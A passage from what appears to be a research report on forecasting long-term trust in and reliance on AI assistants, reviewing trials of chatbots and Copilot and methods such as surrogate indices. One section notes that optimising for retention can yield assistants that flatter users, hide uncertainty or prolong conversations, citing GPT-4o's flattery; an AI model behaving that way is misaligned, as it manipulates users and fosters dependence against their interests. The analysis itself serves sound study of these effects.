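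Clearing the memory may annoy people who lose three months of notes. They may then use the assistant less, which would hide some of what they had learned. A gentler option is to give some people the memory version from the start but prevent it from storing anything new. However, those people would be learning about an assistant that forgets, so they might trust it less and form weaker habits. Going back to the old version for a same-version follow-up has a similar problem, because only one group loses something it had come to depend on.

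Daily samples suit this kind of assistant even less well. People searching the web may not notice a different set of ads for a day, but someone who gets the memory version for one day sees an unfamiliar feature that has not stored anything yet. The firm would do better to give newcomers the new version for several weeks and compare groups that started at different times. It could then see how the effect grows with length of exposure, although each group would be smaller.

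The total effect of keeping the memory version for a year includes both parts. Even if the firm wants only that total, it needs to separate the parts to forecast it, because they may follow different curves. A user's beliefs and habits might settle within a few months, as they did with Google's ads, while the store of projects keeps growing. A single curve fitted to the first 12 weeks would then level off too early.

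## What trials and usage records show about trust and reliance over time

In the models of the previous section, reliance after week four can rise, fall or level off, depending on what people learn and how fast. Several research groups have followed real users for between five days and nearly a year. None of them built a surrogate index, but their later measurements show how wrong a forecast from the early ones would have been. The simplest such forecast, the autosurrogate, carries the first measurement forward unchanged.

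### Liking and attachment over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, to make the chatbot act more or less eager for a relationship. They set the vector's strength to one of five levels from −1 to +1. At positive levels the chatbot was warm, made jokes and simulated emotion, while at negative levels it was cold and formal.

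Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a setting, a topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the versions at any time.

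The autosurrogate from the first session would have been nearly three times too large by the end of the month. Extending the trend in a straight line would have worked well for four weeks, but it fails soon after. The lead would reach zero in the seventh week, and after a year of weekday sessions the warm chatbot would be about 82 points behind on a 100-point scale. The trend can't stay linear, but four weeks of data don't show when it would change. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers commonly use to train models, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

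Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and it is closer to dependence than to trust or reliance. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, by 1.9 points a week, and faster at the warmer settings. Over the same weeks, people reported feeling less understood by the chatbot.

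Engagingness would have been a poor surrogate for attachment. With engagingness as the only surrogate and a fixed weight, the estimated effect on attachment would have shrunk by 62% during the trial, while the measured effect grew. But separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when the question meant something different because people were about to lose the chatbot. The first three weeks of data would not have predicted the final reading, which may partly measure a short-lived reaction to losing it.

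Users also changed in different ways that the averages don't show. Kirk and colleagues grouped people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming more attached, and 23% became more attached while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this last pattern as an early sign of dependency. Noisy ratings may explain some of these cases, but noise should affect all the randomised groups alike, and the pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, by about one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, there was about one extra case for every 11.

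The trial's clearest result on reliance comes from a different comparison, between emotional and political conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice or used its information that week, and whether they wished they could consult it between sessions. The emotional group scored 7.2 points higher than the political group in week one and 10.1 points higher in week four, so the autosurrogate would have underestimated the later gap by more than a quarter. The topics themselves probably explain part of the gap, since a conversation about UK policy gives people little advice to act on. But that was equally true in week one, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

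Relationship-seeking had a smaller effect on reliance, 2.7 points on average. Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

A separate study gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to their intention to seek AI companionship (1.3 points, p = 0.51), whereas it raised that intention by 5.8 points in the four-week trial. Kirk and colleagues randomised people within each study but not between the two, so the difference between these figures does not come from a randomised comparison. The larger figure may reflect more recent exposure as well as more of it, because people in the four-week trial answered at the end of a month of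 conversations, while those in the single-session study answered after a month without any.

The same caution applies to a behavioural test at the end of both studies, in which people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After four weeks, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it once. Within the four-week trial, whether people said goodbye depended on the chatbot's setting, although the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ overall.

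### Trust in the first days and weeks

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after an 80-minute lecture, and again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. The study had no comparison group.

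| Students' own account of their trust | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49% | 39% |
| Did not change | 34% | 24% |
| Fell | 17% | 37% |

Students were about twice as likely to report a decline in trust after extended use as after first use. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" still rose from 2.96 on a five-point scale to 3.08 and then 3.15, though these changes were too small to rule out chance. A forecast from the first two surveys would have had the right direction for average trust but would have done much worse for individuals, because 40% of the 35 students whose trust rose after the lecture said it fell during the project.

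The students gave believable reasons. More than a third said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do what it can't, and over half of those who lost trust mentioned incorrect code. However, the instructor also used the lecture to explain how language models work and deliberately showed some of Copilot's mistakes, so the early rise in trust could be due to good teaching rather than to first use of the tool. The project was also harder than the lecture exercise, and a change of task can lower trust even if people judge the assistant just as accurately as before.

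In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of a feature much like the office firm's memory version. People talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and the third's had no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished all five sessions.

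After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. The questionnaire group started 0.39 points lower on the rating scale, and the gap narrowed by about 0.05 points a session, which would leave it at about 0.2 points by the fifth. A one-day trial would therefore have found a gap about twice as large as the one on the fifth day. At that pace the gap would close around the ninth session, but a five-day trial can't show whether the questionnaire group would then stay level with the third group or become more willing to take the advice.

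The memory group also started behind, by 0.34 points, even though its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions to tailor their answers, which may explain the early gap. If so, a firm that attributed the first day's result to memory would be mistaking the effect of the instructions for the effect of memory. The memory group did not close the gap at a statistically significant rate.

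A test after the last session measured reliance more directly. Participants listed unusual uses for a household object while the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Neither form of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group did accept more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot over four weeks, although people clearly noticed that it remembered them.

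These results suggest that the office firm should not expect a large early effect from its memory version, but they are much weaker evidence about month 12. Users could find a year of project notes hard to give up, even if a few weeks of remembered chat is of little use to them.

In all three groups in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, users found the chatbot more competent, more useful and closer to them with each session. Personalisation did not change how quickly these perceptions changed. Because everyone used a chatbot and the topic changed daily, the trial cannot show that repeated use alone caused this before-and-after change. If repeated use was the cause, comparing the chatbot versions could not detect its effect.

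Even a correct forecast of trust may be a poor guide to reliance. Beacock and colleagues interviewed chatbot users who kept using the chatbot after serious errors because doing so made them feel more capable. They contrast this with an older theory by Bonnie Muir, in which trust in a machine builds in stages as it proves competent and is lost when it fails. De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time while recognising its imperfections. A count of errors would not have predicted who kept using the system in either case.

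### Social use, and what happens when the payments stop

Trials of companionship and emotional support show why a before-and-after change needs a comparison group. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in summer 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day on social or emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi, while the other 60 used AI as they normally would. They balanced the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions. About a quarter of participants dropped out.

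| Change from start to end | Active group | Usual-use group | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | +61% | +28% | 33 (2 to 64) |
| Dependence, all questions | +9% | +10% | −1 (−12 to 10) |
| Dependence, withdrawal questions only | +18% | +16% | 2 (−16 to 21) |

The estimated effect of daily conversations on withdrawal symptoms is close to zero. People told to have daily conversations reported an 18% rise in symptoms, which was statistically significant compared with their own starting point, but the usual-use group, which received no such instruction, reported almost the same rise. Without that group, the result would have looked like evidence that daily conversations create dependence.

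Attachment grew more in the active group, although the interval is so wide that the true difference could be tiny. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot, and one wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." Chandra and colleagues found no significant change in the differences between the groups after the study began, so an early difference in attachment might have been a fair guide to week five. But with so few people, they could have missed a substantial change. The groups also answered slightly different questions, since active users rated the chatbot they had been given and the others rated AI in general.

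Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. On days 7 and 14, the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant, so a trial that stopped after two weeks would have reported an effect that was not found a week later. The early difference might also have been due to chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes in a small sample.

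The follow-up four weeks later is more useful for studying reliance. In each group, 65 people replied. In the chatbot group, 14 (22%) had used the chatbot after the trial ended, and 6 were still using it. In the games group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial, and 26 were still playing.

During the trial, both groups did their daily task on 6.6 days a week. An autosurrogate based on days of use would have predicted no later difference between the chatbot and the games, but the difference was 40 percentage points. The researchers had paid people bonuses for taking part on more days, so days of use reflected the payment much more than the appeal of the task. The same problem would arise if a manager told staff to try a new assistant every day for a month. A surrogate has to be based on use that people choose for themselves, or at least on use under the same incentives as in the period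 the firm wants to predict.

The follow-up is also evidence against the idea that three weeks with a companion chatbot makes people in general dependent on it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out such a chatbot on their own, because Guingrich and Graziano recruited from a pool of paid survey participants. The word games were also a strong alternative to the chatbot.

### Six months with a workplace assistant

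Long randomised trials of assistants at work are closer to the office firm's problem. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, but they did not have to use it. The firms agreed to keep the groups as assigned for six months.

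In the first weeks, the share of workers with access to Copilot who used it in a given week peaked at 55%. In the last two months, it held steady at about 37%. Most of the comparison group had no access, so these figures are close to treatment effects on use. Using the peak as an autosurrogate would have overestimated later use by about half. Dillon and colleagues think the early peak came from people wanting to try something new and from training sessions that some firms offered.

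By contrast, the effect on email was visible in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, so carrying it forward would have given a good forecast. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group, from a starting average of 11.7 hours. Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot regularly, in at least half the weeks, because they were given access. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on over 6,000 of the workers at 56 firms, likewise found that Copilot helped people finish some core tasks faster.

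One probable reason for the contrast is that the people who stopped using Copilot had never saved much time with it. Someone who tries it once out of curiosity counts as a user that week but hardly changes the average time spent on email. If this explanation is right, a measure of what people get done with the assistant would be a better surrogate than the number who open it.

Average use also varied between firms, from 6% of weeks in the lowest to 75% in the highest. A person's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for their earlier habits in email, meetings and documents. The researchers could not observe the cause, but training and management are obvious candidates. A forecast based on individual work habits would miss most of the variation between firms.

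Even a six-month randomized trial may not show what happens after a full launch. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no change in time spent in meetings, and they suggest that such changes require whole teams to agree on new ways of working. If everyone in an office has the assistant, colleagues may start to expect faster replies or longer reports, which would make it harder for a person to use it less. The trial also took place when these tools were new and far weaker than those of late 2026, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

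Two smaller studies followed users without a randomised comparison. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed scientific and administrative staff who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Scientists were reserved about it at first, but their ratings of its effect on productivity and workload rose markedly with experience. Ratings of its technical reliability barely changed. The paper attributes the rise to people learning which parts of their work Copilot was good for. That would make Copilot more useful to them without increasing their trust in it, and it is compatible with the fall in use that Dillon and colleagues saw. For example, someone who learns that Copilot is excellent for meeting notes and poor at everything else may use it in fewer weeks but value it more.

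Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% (11 of 21 people) to 96% (22 of 23). People joined and left between surveys, so some of the increase may come from who answered. The rise is the opposite of the pattern in the Copilot trial, but the difference shows only that use of an assistant does not always decline after the first weeks.

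### Web searches after people adopt a chatbot

An assistant's own logs show only what people do with it. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined what people stopped doing elsewhere. They used desktop browsing records from 2022 and 2023 for 2,041 households that started using a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and counted a household as an adopter once it had used one in three consecutive weeks. Because households weren't randomly assigned to use chatbots, they compared those that had already adopted with those that adopted later.

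| Weeks since adoption | Change in web searches per week | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +18.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 to 19 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 to 47 | −7.1 | 3.5 |

Households averaged 32.7 searches a week before adoption, so the later fall was about 22%. Any trial that ended within four months would have shown either more searching or no change. The early jump is partly an artefact of defining adoption as three weeks in a row of chatbot use, which tends to pick out periods when people are busy at their computers.

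The kinds of searches that fell suggest that people were asking the chatbot their questions instead. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" dropped by a third. Searches for only a website's name did not fall significantly, which makes sense because chatbots at the time rarely provided links. Visits to the chatbots peaked in the weeks used to define adoption, then dropped and recovered slightly. A chatbot company's own logs would have shown this decline in use, but not that people were later doing less without the chatbot.

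It is less certain how much of the fall the chatbots caused. The 95% interval runs from almost no change to about 14 fewer searches a week. Changes in general browsing may also explain part of the fall. When Padilla and colleagues adjust for visits to email, shopping and news sites, the estimated fall shrinks from 9.7 searches to 7.1. They found no significant change in those visits, but their estimate for the later weeks is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

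Padilla and colleagues argue that a hidden cause is unlikely because it would have to do nothing for five months and then have a large effect. They also got similar results after leaving out the earliest adopters. The argument is reasonable against most differences between households but weaker against changes in the chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and an improvement like that affects households that already use a chatbot more than those that don't. The slow decline could therefore combine user learning with better products. A firm forecasting reliance on a fixed version would want only the effect of user learning.

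### How much a trial of ordinary length would catch

Several of the changes in these studies would not have shown up fully in two weeks, a common length for a platform's trial.

| Change | When it happened | Would a two-week trial show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on email with Copilot (Dillon and colleagues) | Within the first month | Probably |
| Narrowing lead of the warm chatbot in engagingness (Kirk and colleagues) | Over four weeks | About half of it |
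| Loss of the early difference in wish for company (Guingrich and Graziano) | Between days 14 and 21 | No |
| Fall in weekly Copilot use to a steady level (Dillon and colleagues) | By the fifth month | The start of it at most |
| Fall in web searches (Padilla and colleagues) | From about week 20 | No |

A three-month trial, at the upper end of the usual range, would be long enough for the first three changes and possibly the fourth, but not for the fall in web searches. That fall is also the least certain result, because it does not come from a randomised trial. The table can't establish a general rule about which outcomes settle quickly, since each row comes from one study with its own users and product. It suggests, though, that trial length should depend on the outcome. A month may be enough to learn whether an assistant saves time on a familiar task but far too short to learn whether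 people have stopped looking things up for themselves.

The direction of the error also varied. Early measurements overstated how engaging the warm chatbot would remain and how many workers would keep using Copilot. They understated the gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations, and did not show the fall in searches at all. A firm could not correct these errors by shrinking every early result by the same percentage.

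These studies measured dependence less well than any other outcome. None of the trials in this section tested people's unaided skill after weeks or months with an assistant, a gap that de Jong also finds in other long studies of trust and reliance. Liu and colleagues did test unaided skill, but after about ten minutes of use. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at stopping, but a person can feel sad about stopping without finding it hard to do. Guingrich and Graziano found that most people stopped using Replika, but did not find out whether the six who continued had tried to stop.

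The Copilot trial had the random assignment and length needed to study dependence, but its records show only whether people used the assistant and how they spent their time. A user who keeps failing to cut back would look the same in those records as a satisfied regular user.

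## The comparability assumption, that past users predict new ones

The weights in a surrogate index come from people who used the assistant before the trial. Those with a month-12 outcome must have started at least a year ago, often with a weaker assistant and for different reasons than the trial's participants. Comparability is the assumption that these differences don't affect month-12 reliance among people with the same surrogates and starting characteristics.

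### How the error grows with the early effect

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error when surrogacy holds but comparability fails:

true effect − estimate = E[ {μ(S, X, trial) − μ(S, X, past)} × (ρ(S, X) − ρ(X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

The term in curly brackets is the gap in average month-12 reliance between trial participants and past users with the same surrogates and starting characteristics. As before, the surrogate score ρ(S, X) is the probability that a participant had the new version, given their surrogates and starting characteristics, and ρ(X) is that probability given only their starting characteristics.

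If the new version doesn't change the surrogates, they don't help predict which users had it. The score then equals ρ(X) and the error is zero, however unusual the past users were. A larger effect on the surrogates moves the score further from ρ(X), so more of the gap becomes error.

In a linear model with one surrogate, the error in the estimated long-run effect is the error in the surrogate's weight multiplied by the effect on the surrogate. If the index gives week-four reliance a weight of 0.6 and the right weight is 0.4, it overstates the long-run effect by 1 point for a version that raises week-four reliance by 5 points, and by 3 points for one that raises it by 15. A constant gap between predicted and actual outcomes cancels when two groups are compared, as may have happened in the job-training test.

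The error is therefore largest for changes with the biggest early effects, which are usually the ones a firm most wants to evaluate. By contrast, the bias from a direct effect shrinks as the surrogates better predict which version a person had. Adding surrogates that respond strongly to the new version can reduce that bias but also make the estimate more sensitive to differences between past users and trial participants.

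### Loneliness, free time and heavy use

Past users chose how much to use the assistant, and whatever led them to use it heavily may also have made them depend on it later. Athey and colleagues point out that if such a shared cause is unmeasured, it violates comparability as well as surrogacy when the mix of versions differs between the trial and the records. The mix does differ in the firm's case, because half the trial participants have the new version and no past user had it.

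A hypothetical companion chatbot has equal numbers of lonely and non-lonely users. Lonely users average 40 minutes a day and later score 3.0 on a dependence scale, while the others average 10 minutes and score 1.5. Within each group, people who use the chatbot more are no more dependent than people who use it less. If minutes have a standard deviation of 7.5 within each group, the best-fitting line through all users' records rises by 0.04 points per minute. The predicted effect of a new version that adds 10 minutes a day would then be 0.4 points, although the true effect is zero.

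In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes. After adjustment for starting scores, those who talked for longer finished the trial lonelier, socialised less with other people and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

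The comparison between versions looks different.

| Version | Average minutes a day | Difference in emotional dependence from text, at equal minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 |

For the same minutes of use, people with a voice version were less dependent than people with text, and both differences were statistically significant. An index based only on minutes, with a weight learned from individuals, would instead predict that voice increases dependence, because voice made people talk for longer.

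That doesn't establish that voice protects people. Fang and colleagues held minutes constant, but the version had itself changed the minutes, so the comparison is no longer purely random. If voice makes everyone talk longer, someone who types for six minutes a day is probably keener on the chatbot than someone who speaks for six minutes, and might have become more dependent with any version. This difference in keenness could produce the negative differences in the table even if voice had no effect on dependence.

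*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased were lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found no significant effect of social chatbot use, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The paper describes its analyses as exploratory and urges caution.

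Building an index requires an estimate of how much the late outcome changes when a new version raises early use. The four-week trial's estimate of the link between minutes and dependence compares people who chose different amounts of use, so it mixes the effect of use with the reasons for it. The 12-month survey can show which change came first, but not whether it caused the other. For example, a divorce might increase someone's chatbot use immediately and their loneliness several months later. Loneliness is also a different outcome from dependence, so even a correct estimate of its link with use could not be used to weight early use in an index of dependence.

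The firm could measure loneliness before the trial and include it among the starting characteristics. In the companion example, a perfect measure would reduce the weight on minutes to zero, the correct value. The survey's conflicting results suggest that loneliness is hard to measure well, and a poor measure would leave part of the error.

### A 21-month test of observational estimates

Large datasets and careful adjustment may not solve the problem. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, the music streaming service. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups and played the groups different numbers of ads from June 2014 to April 2016. The group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour. The effect on listening grew for about a year, then mostly levelled off.

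Goli and colleagues then asked what an analyst without the experiment would have found, using the 18 million listeners in the control group. These listeners still heard different numbers of ads because advertisers wanted to reach some people more than others. The table gives the estimated effect of one extra ad an hour on listening in the final month.

| Method | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
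| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Comparison using advertiser demand by region and age group | −11.5% | −8.9% |

The two more sophisticated methods did worse than the simple comparison. An analyst with only the control group's data could not have known this, and might have been reassured that both methods found a large effect. The sample was so big that ordinary confidence intervals around these wrong answers would have excluded the right one.

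Following the same listeners over time also gave a poor estimate for listening hours. Among people who were active before the experiment, this method estimated the effect of an extra ad at −6.6%, compared with −2.3% in the experiment. Its estimate for days active was much closer, at −2.4% compared with −2.1%. Goli and colleagues had improved the method's estimates by comparing periods 20 months apart, a gap they knew to choose only because of the experiment.

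They think the main problem with hours was a limit on how often a listener could hear the same ad. People who listened all day used up the ads available to them, so heavy listening lowered their number of ads per hour. An assistant with a daily message limit could create a similar problem if it switches people who reach the limit to a weaker model. The heaviest users would then get the worst answers, and a comparison between users could make bad answers look like a cause of heavy use.

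In the experiment, more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free service, whereas the observational data wrongly suggested that fewer would.

Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads rather than the weights in a surrogate index, and the limit on repeated ads is peculiar to their setting. But the first step in building an index also relies on comparing people who differ for reasons the analyst doesn't control. Their experiment is a reason not to assume that more adjustment makes those comparisons more accurate.

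### Older assistants and early adopters

Even if past users had been randomly assigned their early use, the relationship between early use and later reliance could have changed since. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the models that governments used to choose economic policy. For example, past data showed lower unemployment when inflation was higher. But a government that permanently raised inflation to create jobs would not lower unemployment for long, because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and set wages accordingly. The old relationship depended on what people expected under the old policy.

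People's habits with an assistant also depend on what they expect from it. Suppose past users had an unreliable assistant, so they checked five answers a week. A gap in trust would then shrink by week 52 to 40/280, or about 14%, of its week 4 size, as in the confident-tone example.

The current assistant makes fewer mistakes, so people in both arms of the trial check only one answer a week. Between week 4 and week 52, the gap shrinks to 24/72, or a third, of its size. If it is 16.7 points in week 4, an index based on past users predicts 2.4 points in week 52, but the true gap is 5.6. Random assignment does not correct this error, because everyone in the trial has the more reliable assistant and the old weight is wrong for both arms.

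Better assistants could also make early reliance a weaker predictor of later reliance. If several rival products become equally good, someone who hands over many tasks in week four can easily switch to another product by month 12. So the firm can't correct for the age of its data by raising all the old weights.

The kinds of people who use an assistant change over time, as does the product. An early user may have used the assistant heavily in week four because they enjoy trying new tools, then moved on to the next one. A later user may have used it just as much because their employer built it into office work, and that use is more likely to last. Adjusting for a recorded characteristic, such as whether the employer provided the assistant, would help, but only if the records include enough people of both kinds.

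Sigerson and colleagues describe a related problem with the trial sample. Short trials include too many very active users and can miss people who don't log in during the test. New users also keep arriving, so the people who use the product a year from now may resemble neither the past users nor the trial participants.

The firm can check for change by fitting the index separately to people who joined in different quarters. If the weight on week-four reliance has drifted from 0.4 to 0.6, the firm has little reason to expect it to stay at 0.6. Stable weights would be more reassuring, though they couldn't rule out a sudden change when the next model arrives. The firm won't have month-12 outcomes for the newest users until a year after they join.

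### When developers aim at the surrogate

A surrogate can also stop working because a firm starts using it to make decisions. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, one participant gave the example of a platform where activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60. A team could raise the early figure by sending users a notification every seven days. Before the notifications, people who came back on day 7 had usually formed a habit or found something they liked. Afterward, many would come back because of the notification, so activity on day 7 would predict activity on day 60 much less well.

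In a simple model of how this happens, each product change affects the index in two independent ways, through a lasting change in habits and through a temporary effect that is gone by month 12. Both kinds of effect average zero across changes. At first, the lasting effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the temporary ones have a standard deviation of 1. On average, 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of any effect on the index lasts, so a change that raises the index by 5 points can be expected to raise month-12 reliance by 4.

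Developers then start looking for changes that raise the index, and temporary boosts are easier to find. If the standard deviation of those boosts rises to 4 points, only 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, of an effect lasts. The same 5-point rise in the index then predicts a lasting effect of only 1 point. The prediction shrinks because the firm is testing different changes, even though users form habits in the same way as before.

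This can happen without anyone intending to game the measure. If a firm launches only the changes that keep more people coming back in tests, it will gradually select an assistant that retains users. Some of those changes will improve the answers, but others might make the assistant flatter people, end each answer with another question or hide its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor. Early approval may not screen out flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

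A single test has little influence because it only decides whether to keep one change. But Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. It is unclear how much this selection has shaped current assistants, partly because a firm would need long-run measures of dependence to detect its effect.

A target meant to protect users could have the same problem. Suppose a firm promises to keep predicted dependence low and uses daily minutes of use as the surrogate. Developers could meet the target by making the assistant answer faster. Minutes would fall, but people would hand over just as many tasks and might find the assistant even harder to give up.

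### Learning the weights from past experiments

The platform experts at the workshop generally preferred to learn an index from past experiments when they had enough of them. Bibaut and colleagues use this approach to correct for unmeasured traits such as workload.

When the arms are small, chance differences in workload bring back part of the bias. A simple regression across experiments then gives approximately

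estimated weight = r × causal weight + (1 − r) × weight among individuals

where r is the share of the variation in measured early effects that is real and not due to chance.

Suppose the causal weight on week-four reliance is 0.3 and the weight among individuals is 0.6. With 1,000 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance contributes a variance of 2 × 25²/1000, or 1.25, to each measured effect. If the true effects of product changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, r is 1/2.25, or 0.44, and the estimated weight is 0.47. With 10,000 people in each arm, the estimated weight would fall to 0.33.

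Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing the problem in real data by shuffling the records so that the "treatment" groups are random and no true effects remain. A regression across these fake experiments will still find a strong relationship between early and late effects. In the example, r would be zero but the estimated weight would be 0.6.

Bibaut and colleagues avoid this bias by splitting each arm, but their method also assumes that the unmeasured trait does not change the surrogate's effect on the late outcome in a way that skews the comparison. This assumption would fail if, for example, product changes mainly affected people with a lot of free time, whose extra use was less likely to last. The past changes, taken together, must also have moved the surrogates enough for their effects to be distinguishable from noise. Bibaut and colleagues tested the method on data simulated to meet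 these conditions.

The number of long experiments is often a more basic limit. A firm needs at least as many as there are surrogates in the index, and Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few. Long experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to stop a test early when the effect is very large, and are especially quick to end one that is obviously harmful. The index may be least reliable for harmful changes, because so few of them are in the data used to build it.

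Learning an index from experiments doesn't remove the problems of age and gaming either. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from old notification experiments can become outdated as teams try new kinds of notifications, and that one learned from notifications may be misleading for changes in ranking. By the same reasoning, experiments on an assistant's tone might be little help in predicting the effects of a version that remembers its user.

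### Two imperfect measures of a hidden cause

A firm with no past experiments could try the method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026), which corrects for an unmeasured cause by using two imperfect measures of it, called proxies. To correct for workload, the office firm might use the number of meetings in a person's calendar before the trial and a manager's estimate of how busy that person is. The firm would need the meeting count for both past users and trial participants, but the manager's estimate only for past users.

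In its linear form, the method has three steps:

1. Among past users, predict the meeting count from the manager's estimate, the surrogates and the starting characteristics.
2. Predict month-12 reliance from that predicted count, the surrogates and the starting characteristics.
3. Apply the weights from the second step to the trial participants, using their actual meeting counts, and compare the two arms.

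The first step averages out the noise in individual meeting counts. The predicted count then tracks the average true workload of people with the same manager's estimate and surrogates, so the second step can separate the effect of workload from that of early reliance.

Suppose workload accounts for half the variation in week-four reliance and half the variation in each proxy, and independent noise accounts for the rest. The true weight on week-four reliance is 0.3.

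| Method | Weight on week-four reliance |
|---|---|
| Ignore workload | 0.60 |
| Adjust for the meeting count | 0.50 |
| Adjust for both proxies in the ordinary way | 0.45 |
| Proximal surrogate index | 0.30 |

Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. They randomly split data from a randomised trial into two halves, then hid the late outcome in one half and who had been offered training in the other. The surrogates were earnings and employment in years two and three, and the outcomes were from year four. The proxies were whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language.

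| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Effect on share of weeks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fourth-year result | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.9 points (1.1) |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.8 points (0.7) |
| Standard index, adjusted for both proxies | $7.30 (3.69) | 0.8 points (0.7) |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.5 points (2.0) |

The standard index gave an estimate of less than half the true effect on earnings. Hung and Chen attribute the underestimate to a temporary drop in earnings while people study instead of working. In the records, low early earnings are also a sign of lower ability, so the standard index predicts lower later earnings for trainees even though their drop is temporary.

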